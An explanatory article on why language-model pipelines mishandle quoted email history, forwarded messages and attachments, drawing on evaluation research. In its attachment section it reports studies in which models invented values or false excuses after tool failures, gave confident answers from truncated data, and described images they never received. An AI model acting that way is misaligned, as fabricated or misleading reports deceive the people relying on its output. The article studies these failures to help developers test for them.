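# Why language-model pipelines fail on messy and unusual inputs, and how to test for it

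## What are the comprehension and generalisation gaps?

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Most people use one through a chat window, but companies also build models into software that sorts support tickets or extracts figures from contracts, often with nobody reading the result before the next step acts on it. A *pipeline* here is a chain of steps, at least one of them a call to a language model, that turns an input into an output or an action. Developers write the model's instructions, called the *prompt*, once, and the software sends them with every new input.

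Language-model pipelines tend to work on the examples their developers tried but fail on some real inputs. Two gaps cause many of these failures. The *comprehension gap* is what developers do not know about their inputs and outputs because there are too many to read. The *generalisation gap* is a model's failure to apply a clear instruction correctly to some inputs.

Gupta and Husain (2025), in *AI Evals*, a newsletter guide to evaluating this kind of software, use an email pipeline as their example. It extracts the sender's name, summarises the requests and assigns each message to a category. Suppose this email arrives:

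> From: Priya Nair
>
> Could you resend the March invoice and tell me when payment is due? Thanks, Priya

The pipeline returns Priya Nair as the sender, lists two requests and files the message under billing, all of which is right. Then comes another:

> From: Tom Okafor
>
> Did you see Elon Musk on battery prices last night? Anyway, please hold our order until Friday.

This time the pipeline gets the category and the one request right, but it lists the sender as Elon Musk instead of Tom. Nothing crashes, and a format check passes because the name field holds a name. Tom then gets an automatic reply that begins "Dear Elon". Both emails are imaginary, but Gupta and Husain use this same error to illustrate the generalisation gap.

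The *input distribution* is the kinds of input a pipeline receives in use and how often each occurs. A *slice* is a subset of inputs that share a feature, such as all forwarded emails or all emails that mention a celebrity. An *edge case* is an unusual but legitimate input at or beyond the limits of what the developers had in mind, such as a sender with a one-word name when they expected a first name and a surname.

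The *long tail* consists of the many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of traffic. If a system receives 5,000 emails a day and 200 unusual kinds each account for 0.05 per cent of them, any one kind turns up two or three times a day, and a developer could go weeks without noticing it. Together they come to 500 emails a day, a tenth of the total. *The Annotated Guide to the Maven Evals Course*, a collection of company cases from the software vendor ZenML, reports that organisations using DocETL, an open-source system for processing documents with language models, found hundreds of edge cases only after deployment.

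A *failure mode* is a named, recurring way a pipeline goes wrong, such as "returns a public figure from the body as the sender". "Bad extraction" is too vague to be a failure mode because nobody could search for it or count it. Developers find failure modes by reading *traces*, which are full records of single pipeline runs, including the input, every step and the output.

### Three parties and the gaps between them

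*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (Shankar, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes three gaps, two of which are the comprehension and generalisation gaps. The paper presents DocWrangler, a workbench for building pipelines that process collections of documents. Its model builds on the work of the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who described two "gulfs" between a person and a device. The gulf of execution separates what someone wants to do from the means the device offers for doing it, and the gulf of evaluation separates the device's actual state from the user's understanding of it. Shankar, Chopra and colleagues added the data as a third party, which makes three pairs, with a gap in each.

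| Between | Gap | In the email pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and data | Comprehension | Nobody on the team knows how many emails mention a public figure, or what the pipeline does with them |
| Developers and pipeline | Specification | The prompt asks for "the sender's name" and leaves open whether an email address will do |
| Pipeline and data | Generalisation | The top line names Tom Okafor and the model returns Elon Musk |

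The comprehension gap covers a pipeline's outputs as well as its inputs. Reading 5,000 emails at thirty seconds each takes nearly 42 hours, and checking what the pipeline produced from them takes longer still. Volume is only part of the difficulty. A company with five million sales records can compute an average and plot the outliers, but there is no such shortcut for text. Shankar, Chopra and colleagues point out that it is not even clear what an anomalous document would be.

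The *specification gap* is the difference between what developers want and what they wrote in the prompt. Gupta and Husain list what the seemingly specific instruction "Extract the sender's name and summarize the key requests in this email" leaves undecided: how long the summary should be, whether it should be a paragraph or a list, whether implied requests count, and whether to give the sender as a display name, an address, or both. In conventional engineering, a specification would settle these questions. *Specifications* (2024), a paper by researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and elsewhere, defines a specification as a precise description of a component's expected behaviour, inputs and outputs, and attributes much of the difficulty with language models to the ambiguity of natural language. Because a specification must describe the inputs, a team that does not know what its emails look like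 cannot finish one, however well it writes, so the comprehension gap contributes to the specification gap.

The generalisation gap is the set of errors a model still makes when the prompt is good. Shankar, Chopra and colleagues expect it especially with long documents and with tasks that require reasoning about several things at once. Gupta and Husain add that some gap will always exist, because no model will be perfectly accurate on all inputs. That is probably true but not very useful to a developer, who needs to know which inputs fail and how often.

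The three gaps come from the DocWrangler paper by Shankar, Chopra and colleagues. Gupta and Husain credit them to an earlier paper with the same lead author, but *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) doesn't describe them. It describes "criteria drift", observed while nine practitioners graded a model's outputs: people need criteria in order to grade, and grading changes their criteria. This means nobody can write down everything they want before seeing some results, which is relevant to the specification gap and may be why the two papers were confused. A closer predecessor is the "gulf of envisioning" (Subramonyam et al., 2023), the distance between having a goal and formulating a prompt that will achieve it. Shankar, Chopra and colleagues note in a footnote that for document processing this gulf includes all three gaps, so their contribution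 was to divide it.

The model spread mainly through teaching. Shankar runs a course on evaluating AI products with Hamel Husain, a machine-learning engineer and co-author of the newsletter guide. *How to think about evals* (Strick van Linschoten, 2025) describes the first session, held in May 2025, which was largely about the three gaps. Shankar and Husain say in a later guide, also titled *AI Evals*, that they have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. The first chapter of the course textbook sets out the gaps. The course materials included a draft of the pair's book, *Evals for AI Engineers* (2026), which O'Reilly published in October. The book opens with the same difficulty: applications built on language models have no formal specification of what they should and should not do, and their outputs are unpredictable.

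The comprehension gap is harder to close for the course's email pipeline than in the setting where Shankar, Chopra and colleagues first described it. The paper's user is an analyst with a fixed collection, such as the 87 medical transcripts in its worked example, and a patient analyst could read all 87. The course's developer has to handle a continuing stream of emails and can't read the ones that haven't been written yet.

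### Whose mistake is it?

Specification and generalisation failures look alike because both appear as a wrong answer in a field. Strick van Linschoten tells them apart by their remedies. A vague prompt needs more precise wording, while a generalisation failure may need a structural change, such as splitting the task into steps. This is sound advice on where to spend effort, but the developer learns which gap it was only after trying a fix. The remedies also overlap. Some people who tried DocWrangler rewrote their instructions using its suggestions for splitting a task.

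A quicker test, which needs no fix, is to give the prompt and the input to a careful person who knows nothing else about the project and see whether they make the same mistake. If they do, the instruction is at fault. If they get it right, the model misapplied an adequate instruction.

Answering "Elon Musk" for Tom Okafor's email is clearly a generalisation failure, and Gupta and Husain classify it that way too. The prompt specifies the sender's name, the top line gives it, and no careful person would make that mistake. Suppose instead that the pipeline had returned "Tom Okafor" when the developers wanted his email address. A careful person could easily have done the same, so the developers should change the prompt.

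The person must see exactly what the model received, which is often less than what the developer sees. Most pipelines use a *parser*, ordinary software that turns a raw email or file into text or fields for the model. If the parser drops the top line of Tom's email, only two sentences remain, with one name in them and no signature. A careful person would probably write "unknown", but might guess if the prompt demanded a name. The sensible fix is to the parser, because rewording the prompt won't restore the missing line. *Building eval systems that improve your AI product* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) makes the same point about systems that look up documents before answering: models can ignore a good deal of irrelevant text, but they cannot supply facts they weren't given.

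In one of ZenML's cases, AI agents, which are models that operate other software, kept submitting bad requests to a service and received only "HTTP Error 422: Unprocessable Entity" in return. The service had produced a fuller message explaining that a contact needs a first and a last name, but the software in between withheld it. The agents tried random variations until the developers passed the full message through, and then they corrected themselves at once. ZenML classifies this as a specification problem. By the test, too, the models were not to blame, since a person with only that error code would also have struggled. But the agents lacked information, and the wording of the instructions had little to do with the failure.

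Two errors from the DocWrangler study, both involving transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients, fall into different categories. In one, the model listed "muscle aches" among a patient's symptoms when the phrase occurred only in the doctor's question. A careful person listing what the patient reported would not do that, so it counts as a generalisation failure. In the other, a transcript gave a dose as "200g" instead of 200mg, and the model copied it. Careful people might handle this differently, since a pharmacist would correct or query the dose and a typist would copy it. Unless the prompt settles which of the two the developers want, this is a specification failure. A comprehension gap also underlies it, because a developer who does not know that the transcripts contain impossible doses has no reason to write a rule about them.

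That second case is a reason to ask more than one person. Shankar and colleagues gave nine practitioners a pipeline that extracted well-known names from tweets, with a prompt that forbade extracting hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", two experienced practitioners read the same short sentence differently. One wanted Nike left out, and the other wanted it listed without the hash sign. When careful readers disagree like this, the prompt is ambiguous, and any output will be wrong for some of them.

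Under this test, the model should supply anything a sensible stranger would take for granted. That common-sense standard is fair for a word like "sender" but less fair for a firm's private jargon. A prompt that says "flag all T2s" rightly fails the test on every input.

### How people get to know data they have not read

The comprehension gap would matter less if developers read a good sample of their inputs before writing a prompt. Shankar, Chopra and colleagues observed ten people over video. After a fifteen-minute demonstration, each participant spent at least forty minutes on tasks such as extracting symptoms from medical transcripts or finding evaded questions in presidential debates. Data analysts conventionally begin by exploring their data, but all ten participants started writing instructions for the model without first reading the documents.

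All ten participants wrote a prompt before reading the documents, which is striking, but the sample is small. Even if they had been drawn at random from everyone who builds such pipelines, the result would be compatible with about a quarter of that population reading first. In fact, the researchers recruited them from the online community around DocETL, the system on which DocWrangler runs, and four had used it before. Eight of the ten worked on documents the researchers supplied, under a time limit and with no consequences for wrong answers. Someone who will have to answer for misrouted customer emails may well behave differently, though the temptation to write the prompt first is easy to recognise.

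The participants instead learned about the data from the model's outputs. One, a doctor, asked only for symptoms but noticed that a few outputs also included the patient's medical history. The doctor found this useful and changed the prompt to request it, and called the process "prompt rubber ducking", after the programmer's habit of explaining a bug to a rubber duck. Another, working on public safety records, saw that some outputs included people's roles in an incident, and realised that the roles could show whether a document was a witness statement or a legal filing. Six of the ten turned open questions into categories so that they could inspect a chart. One of the six asked for a true-or-false verdict on whether patients trusted their doctors, got "true" for every transcript, and switched to a five-point scale, which showed some variation.

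This is a reasonable way to explore, but outputs show only what the model picked out. Someone could question the misplaced "muscle aches" because it appeared on the screen, but a symptom the model had missed would not have appeared. Participants said that checking every extraction against its document was impractical, and found it much easier to confirm or dismiss specific problems that DocWrangler flagged. But DocWrangler found those problems by having a model review only five outputs after each run. If one document in a hundred goes wrong, a random sample of five will miss it about 95% of the time. Practitioners read traces systematically, which they call error analysis, partly to find the failures that these checks miss.

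Shankar, Chopra and colleagues also put DocWrangler online and studied how strangers used it. Their abstract reports more than 1,500 recorded sessions, but in the body of the paper these are pipeline executions over two months, so a person who ran a pipeline, edited it and ran it again counts at least twice. The users brought their own paid access to a model and had mostly heard of the tool through blog posts and talks, so they were keener than average. The researchers classified the logs with DocWrangler itself and checked a sample of 50 results by hand. The logs record what people changed, but provide much less evidence of why they changed it or whether the changes helped. Most pipelines (82 per cent) used GPT-4o mini, which was a small model even then and is far behind those of late 2026. Its errors are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would get wrong, though the users' habits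 are more likely to have lasted.

When people revised a pipeline within five minutes of the previous version, 47 per cent of the prompts became more specific, 37 per cent kept about the same level of detail and 16 per cent became simpler. Users also used the tool's prompt-improvement feature 150 times, and in more than half of those cases they had written no notes about what was wrong and just wanted a vague prompt improved. One user started with "Extract the information from the ledger" and got a ten-line prompt that named the fields to extract and added that the pages were scans of handwritten documents.

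## Why do quoted and forwarded emails mislead a model?

Many business emails are replies, and email programs usually copy the earlier messages below a reply. This *quoted history* puts several people's words, written on different days, under a single name and date. A developer who writes a prompt before reading the inbox probably expects emails like Priya Nair's request for an invoice, in which one person asks for one or two things. A model that reads a whole reply, quoted history included, as the sender's latest message will get names, figures and tasks wrong, and an email contains less information for telling the parts apart than one might expect.

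### How an email is built

An email begins with *headers*, lines that pair a field name (such as From, To, Date or Subject) with a value. Most people never see some of these, such as Message-ID, which gives the email a unique identifier. When someone replies, their program normally copies that identifier into the reply's In-Reply-To field. Another field, References, lists identifiers from earlier in the conversation. Software can use these fields to work out which message answers which and arrange the conversation as a tree.

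The body of an email follows the headers and can consist of several parts, which can contain further parts. Often one part holds the text as a formatted web page and another holds it as plain text, while images and attached files have their own parts. Indig, Horváth and colleagues (2023), in *Emil.RuleZ!*, worked through 11,245 emails that a public figure had left behind, in Hungarian, Romanian and English. They warn that the formatted and plain versions of a message may differ in content, so a pipeline that uses one version may process different text from what a person reads in the other. The simple conversion tools they tried worked on a demonstration file of two emails but failed on the real archive. In some messages, an antivirus program had added a footer in a different character encoding, which stopped the whole message from decoding.

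The email program pastes quoted history into the message body rather than a separate part, usually under a line such as "On Monday, Helen Marsh wrote:", and the new text normally goes on top. A *forwarded block* is also pasted into the body, under a short list of From, Date and Subject lines that look like headers but are ordinary text anyone can edit or delete. Some programs indent the old text or put a ">" before each line, and others do neither. Signatures and the legal notices that many firms add below them are also body text. A notice asking anyone who received the message by mistake to delete it is literally a request, so a pipeline that lists requests may well include it.

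Replies and forwards use pasted text for different purposes. In a reply, it is mostly background, and the request is in the few new lines at the top. In a forwarded email, the pasted text is usually the point. Suppose Priya emails to ask for the March invoice, and a colleague forwards her email to the shared inbox with the note "Can someone take this?" Her request and her name are both in the pasted text. A rule to ignore everything below the first line would suit many replies but would discard both here. The instruction to extract "the sender's name" is also ambiguous, because the colleague sent the email but Priya wrote the request, so the developers have to decide whom they mean.

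### An old price and the wrong owner

Suppose the firm's pipeline now also records the discount currently on offer and who has promised to do what. Consider an imaginary thread of three messages between Helen Marsh in sales, Piotr Zielinski in finance, and Tom Okafor, the customer.

| Message | From | Answers | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | Helen | – | "The 10% discount is approved. I'll send the contract by Thursday." |
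| 2, Tuesday | Piotr | Message 1 | "Correction: we can only do 8% on this order." |
| 3, Wednesday | Tom | Message 1 | "Thanks. When will the order arrive?" |

Tom has answered Monday's message, perhaps because it was still open on his phone. His email program therefore copies message 1 below his reply and leaves out message 2:

> From: Tom Okafor
>
> Thanks. When will the order arrive?
>
> On Monday, Helen Marsh wrote:
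>
> > The 10% discount is approved. I'll send the contract by Thursday.

The pipeline should record one new request, about delivery, along with a discount of 8% and a contract that Helen still has to send.

If the model receives only this email, it will report 10%, as a careful person would, because the lower figure is not in the input. The pipeline has to fetch message 2.

Suppose the developers realise this and send the whole thread, with the messages joined in order of arrival. Piotr's message is also a reply, so it has its own copy of message 1 below it. The input now contains the 10% figure three times and the 8% figure once. The last figure is 10%, under a header dated Wednesday, the day after the correction. A model that relied on repetition, position or the nearest header date would choose 10%. To get 8%, it has to recognise that two of the three 10% figures are in copies of Monday's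 message, and so are older than the correction even though they come after it. A careful person could do that with three short messages, so a model that still reports 10% has made a generalisation error.

A pipeline can also attribute the promise to the wrong person, even if it gets the dates right. "I'll send the contract by Thursday" doesn't include the writer's name, and in Tom's email only the line above it shows that "I" means Helen. If the parser removes that line and the indentation as clutter but keeps the sentence, the promise appears to be Tom's. The pipeline then records that Tom, the customer, will send the contract, and nobody reminds Helen. The parser causes that error, but the model is at fault if it receives the line and still attributes the promise to Tom.

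Tom's "Thanks" is harder to interpret. He was answering Monday's message and may not have seen Piotr's correction, but in a list sorted by date his reply follows the correction, so he appears to have accepted 8%. The In-Reply-To field records which message he answered, but a parser that passes on only names, dates and text discards it. Someone at the firm might then send an invoice at 8% to a customer who still expects 10%.

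### Why software misses where quoted text begins

One response is to have ordinary software label or remove the old text before the model sees it. *Smart Reply* (2016) describes how Google removed quoted and forwarded messages from the training data for a feature that suggests short answers to emails. It is difficult to find where those messages start.

Relativity's *Supported email header formats*, a help page for software that lawyers use to search large document collections, shows how much email headers vary. It lists dozens of patterns in nine languages, which differ in field order, labels and the placement of line breaks. Dutch alone has six versions of the line that means "Helen wrote", and Korean has eight. A separate table covers date formats, not all of which work in every language. Even so, Relativity describes its method as "best-effort" and warns that it will not handle every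 badly formed message. For example, if stray text comes before the top header, the software treats that text as a reply to the email below it. The nine languages do not include Hungarian or Romanian, two of the three in the archive that Indig and colleagues studied.

People also type answers between the lines of the old message. Suppose Helen had asked Tom which warehouse to deliver to, and he had typed "Leeds" below her question. Software that cuts everything after "Helen Marsh wrote:" would lose his answer. Software that deletes only the lines marked ">" would keep "Leeds" but lose the question, and "Leeds" alone could be an address, a meeting place or part of a signature.

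A language model can look for the boundary instead, since it does not need an exact pattern. Indig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a few worked examples and asked it to separate 100 emails, each containing some number of earlier messages. It succeeded on 77. Most of the failures were emails with a complicated structure and no helpful marks such as ">". GPT-3.5 was already a cheap model in 2023, and a current model would very likely do better, but unmarked text is hard to separate because, without a mark or a "wrote" line, the only clues are in what the sentences mean.

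Quoted history can also help software work out the order of a conversation, even though it confuses a model reading the result as one text. *Searching Personal Collections* (2024), a survey of research on how people search their own files and messages, describes a 1997 proposal to rebuild conversations by comparing wording, on the basis that an email containing a passage from another is probably a reply to it. A 2006 method used undocumented header fields from Microsoft's Exchange mail system where they existed and otherwise matched quoted passages to their originals. Neither approach finds every connection. In the survey's example, a shop may send separate emails when an online order is purchased, dispatched and delivered. Threading does not join these emails because none is a reply to another.

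### What tests on discussion threads have found

The most thorough evidence about branching conversations comes from public forums. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 complete discussions from Hacker News, Reddit and Stack Exchange. The models received every comment, with links showing which comment each one answered. One question, about a thread on unintelligible television dialogue, asks at which comment the longest chain of replies leaves that subject for good. The answer is the eighth, a two-word correction about which service streams a show.

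The models averaged 43.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, 63.0%, when the prompt told it to rule out wrong options first. Five people who read the same discussions averaged 72.4% on a sample of 150 questions. Opus 4.7 scored about 65% on samples with the same mix of questions, so a fairer estimate of its gap to human readers is about seven points. The models did best, averaging 59.8%, on questions about the role of a single comment in its immediate context. Their average fell to 50.7% on questions about how a reply related to the comment it answered, and to 38.6% on questions that required comparing separate branches.

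Liu and colleagues also withheld or scrambled parts of the input for subsets of the questions. Given only the question, the models still averaged 38.0%, so reading tens of thousands of words of discussion added only about six points for the average model. When the researchers shuffled the comments, accuracy was 40.4%. They reasonably take this as a sign that the order of a discussion contributes to the answer, but the drop is small enough to suggest that the average model made little use of it. Selecting comments by search did not help either. When the models saw only the 20 or 50 comments that a standard search ranked highest, they averaged between 37% and 39%, and the searches had found less than a third of the comments that the question writers cited as evidence. A pipeline that looks up single messages from a long email thread also risks missing relevant messages.

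The strongest model, Opus 4.7, misapplied the question's criterion more often than it lost track of the thread. Liu and colleagues examined 50 questions that it got wrong even after they had shown it the relevant part of the discussion. In 60% of these it had applied the criterion too broadly, too narrowly or otherwise incorrectly, for example by counting a comment that did not qualify. In 16% it had misread the structure of the thread. In a separate trial on 510 questions, pointing the model to the right part of the thread raised its score from 63.1% to 66.7%, while supplying the correct label for each comment raised it to 81.4%. This comparison is a little unfair because the labels reveal much of the answer, but it is consistent with the errors they examined.

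These percentages can't be used as error rates for email. The forum questions are harder than "who sent this and what do they want?", and the tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026. But the forum data is also much cleaner than an inbox. Each comment appears once, with its author and a link to its parent, while an email pipeline may pass on several copies of a message and no links.

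Other research supports keeping the links. Ravi, David and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning Analysis*, had models label what students were doing in group discussions, such as agreeing with someone or building on an idea. The models did better when the transcript showed which remarks belonged together. Speech has no reply headers, so someone has to add those connections, and in earlier work that Ravi and colleagues cite, trained researchers marking up the same conversation agreed from 15% to 87% of the time. In email, the sender's program has usually recorded the link already, so the parser only has to keep it.

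It is less clear how much branching matters in an ordinary inbox. When Olabisi, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) chose data to test *ThreadSumm*, their method for summarising nested discussions, they passed over an existing set of emails because it had few participants and mostly linear reply chains. A thread in which each person answers the latest message avoids the problem with Tom's "Thanks", but it still accumulates copies of old figures. They also warn that a summariser which favours early text will give too much weight to whoever wrote first. In Tom's thread, joined from oldest to newest, that summariser would favour the 10% discount.

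### What tests on email have measured

Email benchmarks published in 2025 and 2026 measure other things well enough, but none of the three below isolates the effect of quoted history.

In *EmailBench*, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) built a simulated office at Microsoft with 65 invented messages, a calendar, contacts and to-do lists. They gave eight model configurations 206 tasks, such as sorting messages into folders by project or arranging a meeting from an email discussion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its individual operations ran without an error. A valid operation raises no error when it is applied to the wrong message, as with "Dear Elon".

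The low pass rate is partly due to the test itself. Some tasks needed tools that the models did not have, and 30 concerned a user whose mailbox was not the one supplied. After a model moved a message, the mailbox might still show it in its old place. Leaving out 54 tasks with known mismatches of tools or users lowered Sonnet's score to 28.3%, so these mismatches alone do not explain the failures, although the remaining tasks were also a different mix. Singh and colleagues ran each configuration once and used some models that are now well behind the best. Their benchmark is better evidence that successful operations are a poor measure of finished work than of how well models read email.

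The text of an email may not contain everything a model needs to classify it. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) compared eleven systems on 231 Italian and English emails from his own inbox. The best model not trained on his mail assigned the right message type 74% of the time. The category "other" consisted almost entirely of messages Lucca had written himself, and every model not trained on his mail scored below 0.3 on it in F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A simple classifier trained on his labelled emails scored 0.83. The models saw the sender, subject and text but were not told whose inbox it was, so a stranger given the same information would have struggled too.

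The sender's relationship to the owner was similarly hard to infer. The best of three models Lucca tested got it right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. When another email from the same address had a label, copying that label was right 98.6% of the time, but only 63% of the emails had such a match. A firm's pipeline is therefore better off looking up whether Helen is a colleague or a customer in a contact list before it calls the model. Lucca's test covers one person's mail and does not measure whether old messages confuse a model. He kept at most 1,500 characters of each body, which would cut off much of any long quoted history.

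A third test is less similar to the running example than it looks. *Political Email Extraction Leaderboard* (Willison, 2025) reports on a benchmark that Derek Willis built from 1,000 political fundraising emails. The model has to find the disclaimer that begins "Paid for by" and return the committee's name. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 95.4%, and the other six models listed scored between 83.9% and 92.9%. The prompt also asks for the person named as the email's author, which is close to the sender field in the running example, but the leaderboard scores only the committee name. It therefore measures whether a model can copy a name from a labelled place in a mass mailing, which normally contains no conversation to misread.

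The one test that uses a thread full of quoted history comes from iGPT, a company that sells email preprocessing as a remedy for the problem. In March 2026 an iGPT employee published an article on HackerNoon, a technology site, about how five models handled a single sales negotiation. The thread was real, with the names changed, and had 31 messages from eight people. Quoted copies increased its length from about 11,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to about 47,000. Three of the five models reported a 15% discount that the seller had since cut to 12%. Two attributed a technical colleague's promise to the salesman who had written the most messages. Mistral Large 3 listed a dropped feature as agreed and cited message 21, where the relevant sentence was only a quoted copy of message 9.

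These are the same errors as in Tom's thread, so they can happen with capable models. The test doesn't show how often they happen, because the author chose this thread for its combination of forwarding, branching and repeated quotation. The HackerNoon article also attributes some of the mistakes to repetition, but the test did not compare the same thread with more and fewer copies while keeping everything else fixed. The article's figures for the company's own product deserve particular caution, because it reports an average improvement of 29 percentage points, yet all six measures in its summary table improve by at least 33.

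## What goes wrong when the information is in an attachment?

Quoted history gives a model too much text. An attachment more often leaves it with too little, because other software has to find the file, open it and convert it before the model can read any of it. Suppose a supplier emails the firm:

> From: Marta Lindqvist
>
> Here is the invoice for the £4,200 order. Could you pay it by Friday?

The attachment is a three-page scanned PDF. The first two pages list the goods, which come to £4,200. The third deducts £350 for items the firm returned and gives the amount due as £3,850. If the pipeline also records how much to pay, it should record £3,850.

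### From the inbox to the model

| Step | Typical error | Amount the pipeline might record |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the file | The parser keeps only the email's text and drops the PDF | £4,200, from the email body |
| Open it | The file has a password, and the software carries on without it | £4,200, from the email body |
| Convert it to text or images | The software misreads a digit | £3,350 |
| Cut it to length | The third page goes missing | £4,200, the total of the goods |
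| Hand it to the model | The model gets every page but picks the wrong figure | £4,200, the total of the goods |

Four of these five faults produce the same wrong amount, so the output doesn't show which one occurred. A developer needs a trace that includes exactly what the model received. If it contains three legible pages, the model made the mistake, but if it contains two pages or none, the fault lies in an earlier step.

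Some attachments can't be opened by the pipeline at all. Anthropic's *PDF support* page, for instance, rules out PDFs with passwords or encryption. A service normally returns an error when it refuses a file, but developers often write code that catches errors and continues. The pipeline would then process the email body without the attachment.

Converting an attachment to text can also introduce errors. A PDF exported from an accounting program usually contains its text, but a scan is only a picture, so software has to recognise the characters in it (*optical character recognition*, or OCR). In *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025), a benchmark of invoice processing, models did much worse on international bank account numbers than on other fields, even with clean invoices, and often confused a zero with the letter O. A misread word is easy to guess from the words around it, but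 a misread character in an account number can't be guessed from the other characters. In a table, a parser can also lose the line between two columns, so that a quantity of 2 and a price of 150 become "2 150", which many Europeans would read as 2,150.

Other content disappears because of the file's format. OpenAI's interface sends a model both the text and the page images of a PDF, but only the text of a Word document, according to the company's *File inputs* page. If Marta had pasted her scan into a Word file, the model would have received an almost empty document. For spreadsheets, the interface parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary, so a total in row 1,200 would be missing.

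Hidden rows and sheets are harder to plan for because a parser that skips them may lose figures that the total depends on, while one that reads them may pass on an old price list that the sender had hidden. OpenAI's page does not cover this case, so developers need to test a file with hidden rows and check what reaches the model. They can also test other features of real workbooks. *From Rows to Reasoning* (2026), which proposes a way of searching spreadsheets, describes workbooks with thousands of rows across several sheets and with receipts embedded as pictures.

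Length limits can cause obvious or silent failures. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could fill in fields from 35 PDFs, including ten credit agreements that averaged 137 pages. Both Claude models scored zero on the agreements because Anthropic's service refused PDFs of more than 100 pages at the time, while the four models from Google and OpenAI got between 81% and 87% of the fields right. Anthropic now allows 600 pages, or 100 for models with a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

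A pipeline can drop part of an attachment and still return an answer. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026) compared extracted text with page images. They sent at most 50 page images per request and discarded the rest. On a public set of PDFs, GPT-5.4 answered 68.6% of questions correctly from images when every document was within this limit. Adding longer documents lowered that to 63.5%, and the model still returned answers about them without having received their later pages. With extracted text, which had no limit, adding the longer documents barely changed accuracy.

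### Why the model answers anyway

If the PDF is missing, the model receives a prompt that asks for an amount and an email that contains one. Only the phrase "Here is the invoice" suggests that something is missing. A careful person might write "see attachment", but if the form required an amount, they might enter the £4,200 from the email.

Whether the software reports the gap makes a large difference. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on looking up values such as account balances in simulated company systems, where every lookup was set to fail. When the system returned an error status, the model never invented a value or gave a false excuse under the main prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, it did one or the other in 45% of cases where the value was replaced by "[REDACTED]", 8% where the result was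 empty, and 3.5% where the response was visibly cut off before the value.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found truncation much riskier than that last figure suggests. They gave four models tasks involving files and databases and interfered with the models' tools. Incomplete data led to a confident wrong answer in 38% of runs, more than any other fault, whereas 78% of runs with a "permission denied" error ended with the model reporting failure or giving no result. In one example, a model received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

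The two results probably differ because the cut in the first experiment removed the requested value, which left an obvious gap, while the half table in the second looked like a whole one. Marta's invoice without its third page is closer to the half table, since two pages of goods that add up to £4,200 look like a complete invoice. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, an instruction never to invent values did not help with incomplete data. This makes sense, because the model had added up real numbers rather than invented any.

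Models can also fail to notice that a file is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 questions about images without including the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time, down to details such as number plates. A model in a pipeline is in the same position when an upload fails without an error.

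Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the best current models are unlikely to have the same exact rates. DeepSeek-V4, the best performer in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, still gave fabricated answers in 27% of runs with incomplete data. Sethi and colleagues' lookup experiments also had no alternative source for the missing value, while Marta's email provides a believable one.

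### How accurately software reads documents

Scores on OmniDocBench, the most widely used test of document parsing, suggest that the reading step is nearly solved. Version 1.6 contains 1,651 PDF pages of ten document types. The overall score averages how closely a parser's text, formulas and tables match the correct versions, according to *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026). *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) lists three small specialised parsers that score between 96.5 and 97 out of 100.

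Two of those three do much worse on a newer test set. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 generated pages, including invoices, medical records and contracts. Each page comes in a clean version, a digitally damaged version and a "real" version that someone has photographed, photocopied or shared as a compressed screenshot. TeleOCR, which led the three on OmniDocBench, scored 87.2 on the clean pages and 69.1 on the real ones. OvisOCR2 fell from 81.5 to 66.5. Across 58 models, scores fell by an average of 11.6 points from clean to real pages. The content is identical, so the loss comes from the condition of the page. General-purpose models lost less than specialised parsers, and Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best score on real pages, at 75.7.

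Scores such as 75.7 or 97 don't show how many facts are wrong or whether the important ones are right. If a page has 2,000 characters and the parser turns £3,850 into £3,350, the text is still 99.95% correct. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *ParseBench-2* by weighting errors by their consequences. On their 4,317 pages, a parser loses at least ten points out of 100 for changing an amount, but none for a harmless change such as writing 1,250 as 1250. The best parser scored 90.1. The weights reflect the researchers' own judgement, and their employer, LlamaIndex, sells a parser, but weighting errors by their consequences suits an invoice much better than counting characters does.

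Some of the worst information losses happen even when the parser transcribes every character correctly. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which someone had crossed out "ninety (90)" days and replaced it with sixty. The parser kept all the words but dropped the crossing-out, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the model that processed the result attributed it to a drafting error. A careful person with only that text might have done the same, so the error is the parser's, even though the parser would get a perfect score for character accuracy.

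Sun and colleagues tested this more widely on 570 difficult industrial documents, using a system that searches parsed text for relevant passages and has a model answer from them. They compared the text from one of the better parsers with a correct transcription. For documents where crossing-out, colour or underlining carried meaning, using the parser's version lowered the share of relevant evidence found by about 11 points and the accuracy of answers by 41. The search still found much of the right text, but without the formatting that carried its meaning. For very long or very wide pages, both measures fell by 20 to 22 points, which suggests that the evidence was lost before it reached the model. Developers can run the same comparison on a failed email by typing out the attachment correctly and running the model again. If the answer is now right, the parser was probably at fault.

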